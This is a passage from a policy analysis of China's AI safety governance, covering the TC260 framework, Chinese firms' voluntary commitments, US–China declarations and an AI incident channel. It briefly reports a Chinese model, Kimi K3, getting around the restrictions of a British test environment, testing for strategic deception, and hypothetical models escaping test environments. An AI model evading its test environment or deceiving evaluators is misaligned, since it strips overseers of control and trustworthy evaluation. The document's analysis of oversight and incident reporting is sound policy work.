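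TC260 recognises in version 3.0 that users may remove or weaken an open model's safeguards, and that a developer cannot repair every copy at once. It also criticises closed models because outsiders can't easily audit their safety rules. But version 2.0 proposed only to strengthen the assessment of how flaws spread from open models, a remedy Sheehan and Singer call "unsatisfying". A regulator concerned mainly with loss of control would probably want to test the most capable models for dangerous abilities before anyone published their weights. China doesn't require such tests, and introducing them could delay the releases on which its companies' international success depends.

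### What Chinese developers do

In December 2024, 17 Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Alibaba and Tencent, signed voluntary AI Safety Commitments. They promised to look for severe threats by attacking their own models, to be open about what the models can and cannot do, and to set up internal safety structures. Singer (2025) notes in *DeepSeek and Other Chinese Firms Converge with Western Companies on AI Promises* that these commitments strongly resemble those that mostly Western companies had made at a summit in Seoul in May 2024. An alliance guided by the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology led the effort. The alliance's earlier proposals had contributed to the rules on algorithms and deepfakes.

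The Chinese text leaves out the central element of the Seoul commitments, which is that companies define red lines for dangerous capabilities and decide in advance what to do if a model crosses them. Singer suggests that Beijing may have found red lines too restrictive while it was trying to revive the economy. Without them, a company can find a dangerous capability in testing and still release the model without breaking its commitments.

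Research bodies led by the same ministry's think tank published an expanded version in July 2025. It added preventing frontier risks and more international cooperation, according to 安全内参, a Chinese security news site, and the think tank promised to follow up through disclosure and testing. *Is China Serious About AI Safety?* (Elmgren, Singer and Guest, 2025) notes that DeepSeek was missing from this second round. A reader disputes this in a comment below the article, saying that the new text was a plan for future work that companies had not yet been asked to sign, and that DeepSeek and others had just disclosed how they were carrying out the first commitments. DeepSeek's absence is therefore weak evidence that it had lost interest.

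Elmgren and colleagues found that, as of October 2025, none of the Chinese companies that had signed the Seoul commitments had fulfilled them, though compliance elsewhere was also uneven. The best Chinese work came from the Shanghai AI Laboratory, which worked with the consultancy Concordia AI to publish a detailed framework for managing frontier risks. The laboratory then tested Chinese and foreign models for dangers such as strategic deception and help with weapons. It also used testing software from Britain's AI Security Institute. This shows that Chinese researchers can do such work and consider it worthwhile, but most of the country's powerful models come from companies.

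SemiAnalysis's count of published safety results suggests that those companies' promise of openness has changed few releases. Some developers do acknowledge the danger. Thorbecke cites a DeepSeek paper, co-written by the company's founder, that calls agents' behaviour "untrustworthy". Chinese models have also begun to show the problems TC260 describes. In August 2026, Kimi K3 got around the restrictions of a British test environment.

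Recognising the danger has not made Chinese companies more cautious about the research that worries TC260 most. jacquesthibs reports that Zhipu wants its next model to be "fully self-training", and that Tencent's chief AI scientist calls recursive self-improvement "a very plain idea". Eric Xu, Huawei's rotating chairman, wondered whether Chinese AI was advanced enough to encounter the risks that American companies were debating. He suggested that Chinese developers might need to speed up to experience those risks themselves, but acknowledged the need for balance.

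## Whether domestic rules predict acceptance of international limits

China's worry about losing control of AI may lead it to make commitments to other countries. That depends partly on whom TC260 was writing for, but more on what Chinese leaders and diplomats have agreed to since 2023.

### Who the Framework is for

The Framework's warnings are more likely to reflect what Chinese experts believe and what regulators will do next if TC260 wrote it mainly for Chinese officials and companies. If TC260 wrote it mainly for foreigners, the Framework is diplomacy, and its warnings may be there to make a good impression.

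Sheehan and Singer conclude that the main audience for the AI Safety Governance Framework is domestic. TC260 released version 2.0 during China Cybersecurity Week, a domestic event that the CAC runs every September, rather than waiting for the UN General Assembly a week later. At the UN, China instead presented a vague "AI+ International Cooperation Initiative" that encouraged other countries to copy its plan for spreading AI through the economy. The first edition of the framework had also led to domestic standards within months, which would have been unnecessary if it were only meant for publicity.

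Some evidence supports the other side. The first two editions came with official English translations. In version 2.0, TC260 described the first edition as a way to carry out China's Global AI Governance Initiative, a set of diplomatic principles from 2023, and to "promote consensus" among governments. A few passages propose that countries share information about new AI threats, and version 3.0 calls for shared norms on catastrophic risks. The English text of the first edition was also firmer than the Chinese about the risk of AI seizing control. The wording may have been strengthened for foreign readers, or a translator may have left out a qualifier.

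Sheehan and Singer think that China wants to lead by example with the Framework, but is "not laying the groundwork for any specific international agreement". If they are right, the Framework is mixed evidence that China would accept one. Its warnings are more believable because TC260 wrote them for a domestic audience, but that also means TC260 wasn't telling other governments what China would accept.

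### Declarations

China's diplomatic record is more direct evidence. These are the main steps since 2023:

| Date | Step | China's part |
|---|---|---|
| November 2023 | Bletchley Declaration on advanced AI | Signs, with 27 other countries and the EU |
| May 2024 | US–China talks on AI in Geneva | Attends the only round held under President Biden |
| September 2024 | "Blueprint for Action" on military AI | Does not endorse it |
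| November 2024 | Biden–Xi statement on nuclear weapons | Agrees that humans must control the decision to use them |
| September 2026 | US–China channel for AI incidents, and further talks | Agrees to both |
| November 2026 | Trump–Xi position on military AI | Agrees, according to the US government |

The Bletchley Declaration, which China signed at the first international AI safety summit, warned of "serious, even catastrophic, harm" from the most capable models. Signing it didn't require China to change anything, so a government would have signed whether it was worried about AI or only wanted a seat at the summit. But China doesn't sign every non-binding text. It stayed out of the 2024 blueprint on military AI, which about 60 countries, including the United States, endorsed. Its signatures therefore carry a little information, although they may depend more on what a text means for the Chinese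 military than on how much China fears AI.

The statement on nuclear weapons is more specific, but neither country was known to want a machine to decide whether to launch, so neither had to give up a plan. Outsiders also can't check how either country's command system works.

The position on military AI is the least certain of these. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), a Reuters report, relies on a television interview with Scott Bessent, the US treasury secretary, after Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent first said that humans should be involved in "any military decisions" that AI makes, and later that no "major military operation" should start without a human. A drone that chose its own target would break the first rule but might not break the second.

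The official Chinese account, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), does not mention military AI. It reports only that Xi called for more communication and coordination to guard against AI's safety risks and keep AI under human control. That is compatible with Bessent's version, but a commitment that only one side has described is weak even for a declaration. *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that nine days after the meeting, neither government had explained how the position would work in practice.

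### The incident channel and the November talks

China has moved further on exchanging information. At a summit in Beijing in May 2026, Trump and Xi agreed to start government talks on AI, the first of Trump's presidency, according to Washington Examiner's *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September* (2026). The two sides held a first exchange in September during trade consultations. China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) called the exchange candid and constructive.

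Xi then visited Washington, and both governments announced a channel for AI incidents and another round of talks. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (ChinaTechNews, 2026) quotes the two official texts, which are almost identical. The White House promised the next exchange "by November 2026", and China's State Council "in November 2026". The White House also said that both sides would call the technology "super intelligence", Trump's preferred term (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*), but the Chinese text calls it AI.

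Matching announcements from both capitals make this commitment much firmer than the one on military AI. But the governments left out nearly all the terms that would constrain them, so either could join the channel and never send a message. Berkowitz noted that they had not said which incidents would justify using it or what a warning would contain. By 17 November they had still not said who would staff it or what would happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

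The November round was the obvious place to settle those details, but there is no public sign that it took place. On 8 October a reporter asked Mao Ning, a spokeswoman for China's Foreign Ministry, when the dialogue would meet and whether senior officials would attend. She referred the reporter to the "competent department", without naming it. According to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026), Bessent said on 10 November that the Shenzhen summit would advance the dialogue, and that he expected the two sides to exchange good practices for testing advanced models before release. The summit ended without either government announcing a separate session on AI. On 24 November the Chinese business outlet Caixin published an article by Gilad Abiri on AI talks, with a caption that still described the next round as set for that month. Officials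 may have met quietly or postponed the meeting, but neither government had published any results by early December.

A Chinese commentary gives some idea of what Beijing might have wanted from the talks. Wallstreetcn's *玉渊谭天：中美11月人工智能对话谈什么* reprints an article by Yuyuan Tantian, a social media account linked to the state broadcaster, which cites a person involved in the Chinese side of the negotiations. The article sets out three subjects for November:

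- a shared way to classify and grade AI risks, including which kinds of model behaviour count as a serious loss of control;
- rules on which incidents to report, how quickly and with what information, and on what should happen if a country fails to report;
- a wider framework that gives China a full part in discussions of AI and lets more countries be heard.

The second item would be a real commitment. The article argues that governments need a record of incidents to learn how the risks develop, and that a verbal promise isn't enough. Consequences for silence would make the channel harder to ignore than any arrangement the two governments have announced. But an article on a media account doesn't bind the Chinese government, and Beijing may use such accounts to test ideas or appear ambitious.

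The first item complicates Sheehan and Singer's view of the Framework. TC260 has been working on a domestic scheme for grading AI risks since 2025, and two countries would need a scheme like this to decide which incidents deserve a warning. TC260 may not have designed it for this, but Chinese negotiators could still use it. Domestic rules would then make an agreement easier to carry out, even if they gave little evidence of whether China wanted one.

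The generative AI measures exempt unreleased systems, which could weaken the channel. Unless another rule requires developers to report an escape during internal testing, Chinese officials might learn of it too late to warn anyone. Abiri proposes that the two countries next discuss what developers must do before they release a system, which would start to address this problem.

### What China's safety institute does

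Britain and the United States each have a government institute that tests advanced models for dangerous abilities. China's self-described counterpart is the China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA), which began work in February 2025 with an event alongside the AI summit in Paris. *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers* (Singer, Elmgren and Guest, 2025) gives the fullest account of the association, based on dozens of interviews.

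CnAISDA is a network of existing bodies, including Tsinghua University, the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, the Shanghai AI Laboratory and research groups under the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology. It mainly represents China in international discussions of AI, including those with other countries' institutes, and also advises the Chinese government. As of mid-2025, several of its members tested models, but CnAISDA itself did not, and it had no power to make companies submit to tests. Its leaders' claim to have the government's support is convincing, but its formal relationship with the government is unclear, and its listed address and telephone number belong to Tsinghua.

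The network's two names reflect its double purpose. The English name puts safety before development, while the Chinese one (中国人工智能发展与安全研究网络) puts development first.

Singer and colleagues believe that the experts behind CnAISDA, including Andrew Yao and former vice-minister of foreign affairs Fu Ying, are sincerely worried about catastrophic risks. The government's reasons for backing these experts are less clear, but Singer and colleagues think the main one is probably a wish to take part in global discussions. A government with that wish would have approved CnAISDA whether or not it was prepared to accept limits. China's willingness to discuss advanced AI outside the UN, its usual choice of forum, is more informative, because a government that wanted to avoid the subject could have insisted on the UN and waited.

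CnAISDA could help China exchange testing methods with other countries, since its members have testing experience. It would be less useful for checking compliance with a limit, because that requires access to companies' unreleased models and the authority to demand it.

### Verified limits

There is no public record of China offering or refusing to accept a verified limit on AI, and no government appears to have formally proposed one to it. China came closest to an offer in the Global AI Governance Initiative, where it supported discussing an international institution to govern AI within the UN. In the same text, China insisted that all countries have an equal right to develop AI, and it did not mention inspections.

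There is no direct evidence, so China's behaviour in arms control is a better guide than its domestic AI rules. China joined the Chemical Weapons Convention in 1997 and allows international inspections of its chemical plants, so it doesn't reject foreign inspection on principle. But in 2020 it refused to join nuclear arms talks with the United States and Russia because its arsenal was much smaller than theirs. At Shenzhen in November 2026, Trump, Xi and Vladimir Putin promised a dialogue on nuclear risk but made no new arms control agreement, according to related coverage in EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). China seems to accept limits that apply equally to everyone and to resist those that would keep it behind a rival.

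An AI limit could be of either kind. A cap on computing power at today's levels could preserve the American lead, which would give China good reason to refuse it. A ban on systems more capable than any that now exist would stop the leader first, so a country that expected to lose the race might welcome it. China would still have to trust that American companies were not secretly developing such systems.

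Checking compliance would be particularly sensitive because inspectors would probably want to know how many advanced chips each country has and where they are. Washington could use that information to tighten its controls on chip exports.

### Sovereignty and rivalry

That worry has a basis in current events. In the week of the Shenzhen summit, the US Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced chips, including chips in overseas data centres that Chinese companies rent. AsiaOne also reports Bessent's view that the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models is for American laboratories to keep their lead. The US government was therefore proposing cooperation on safety to Chinese officials while openly trying to keep China behind.

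Some Americans have also defended the talks in terms that could confirm Chinese suspicions. In July 2026 former US officials argued that safety talks would give Washington valuable insight into China's advances and vulnerabilities (Chow 2026, *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests*). They were trying to persuade sceptics at home, but officials in Beijing can read the argument as a description of intelligence gathering.

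According to Asia Times (2026), state media and other Chinese commentators claimed that the Trump administration wanted the AI talks because it feared that China was gaining the upper hand. They expected Washington to tighten its controls anyway, and argued that this would only push Chinese companies towards self-sufficiency. Beijing dismisses calls for a slowdown out of the same suspicion, as these calls have come just as China is catching up.

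In version 3.0, TC260 complains about export controls and treats American policy as a risk to *anquan*, so Chinese negotiators could present relief from those controls as part of any deal on AI safety. They made a similar link at the 2024 Geneva talks, where they criticised American restrictions on China's AI industry. Such a demand might be a sincere condition for an agreement or a convenient way to prevent one.

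China's preferred forums reflect its concern for status and sovereignty. It favours the UN, where every country has a voice and developing countries often share its dislike of technology controls. In July 2025 Premier Li Qiang also proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization, probably with headquarters in Shanghai. Chinese officials presented it as a way to share the benefits of AI with developing countries and to coordinate rules and standards. Their proposal didn't include inspecting members' models. Asia Times reported that China formed AI partnerships with 28 countries, mainly in the Global South, at the 2026 World AI Conference in Shanghai.

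These partnerships promote Chinese influence and exports whether or not they make AI safer. They are also poorly suited to limiting the most advanced systems, because China and the United States produce most of them. The bilateral channel between the two countries is more relevant here, and China agreed to it although it prefers larger forums.

### The untested offer

At Shenzhen, Trump and Xi appeared to take opposite sides. Trump said the United States opposed global regulation that could control or stifle AI, while Xi urged coordination on safety. Trump had taken a similar position in September. According to The Straits Times, he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership.

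A government risks little by proposing an agreement that the other side will almost certainly reject. Suppose a government is unwilling to accept a limit on AI and would lose 100 points if the limit took effect, but would gain 5 points of goodwill abroad just by proposing it. (These numbers are invented too.) If the government thinks there is a 2% chance that its rival will agree, it expects to lose 2 points and gain 5, so the proposal is worthwhile. If the chance is 50%, the expected loss rises to 50 points, and the government does better not to propose the limit.

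The more firmly Trump rejects global rules, the safer it becomes for Xi to support them. But a government that wanted an agreement would also propose such rules, and would have no reason to stop because its rival had refused. If willing and unwilling governments are equally likely to make the proposal, observers should not raise their estimate of China's willingness to accept an agreement because of it, or lower that estimate on the theory that Xi must be bluffing.

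Xi also offered less at Shenzhen than the contrast suggests. He called for communication and coordination, which Trump could have accepted without agreeing to any global regulation, and he did not propose a verified limit for Trump to turn down. EconoTimes points out that the Chinese Foreign Ministry's account describes no specific safety mechanism and has Trump also calling for cooperation on "super intelligence".

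The Biden years are a partial test, since that administration was more open to international commitments on AI. China signed the Bletchley Declaration, attended the talks in Geneva and agreed to the statement on nuclear weapons. The Geneva talks had no second round before Biden left office, and it isn't clear which side was more responsible for that. China accepted modest commitments when they were available, but the United States did not offer a verified limit then either.

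China's response to a specific American proposal would be better evidence of its willingness to accept international limits than another speech. Washington could, for example, offer to report within a fixed number of hours every case of a model escaping its test environment, if China did the same. Beijing would find it hard to explain a refusal, because Yuyuan Tantian has already called for deadlines and consequences of this kind. Acceptance would require both governments to admit failures to a rival. Trump and Xi have another opportunity to discuss such a proposal in mid-December, when they are due to meet at the G20 summit in Miami.
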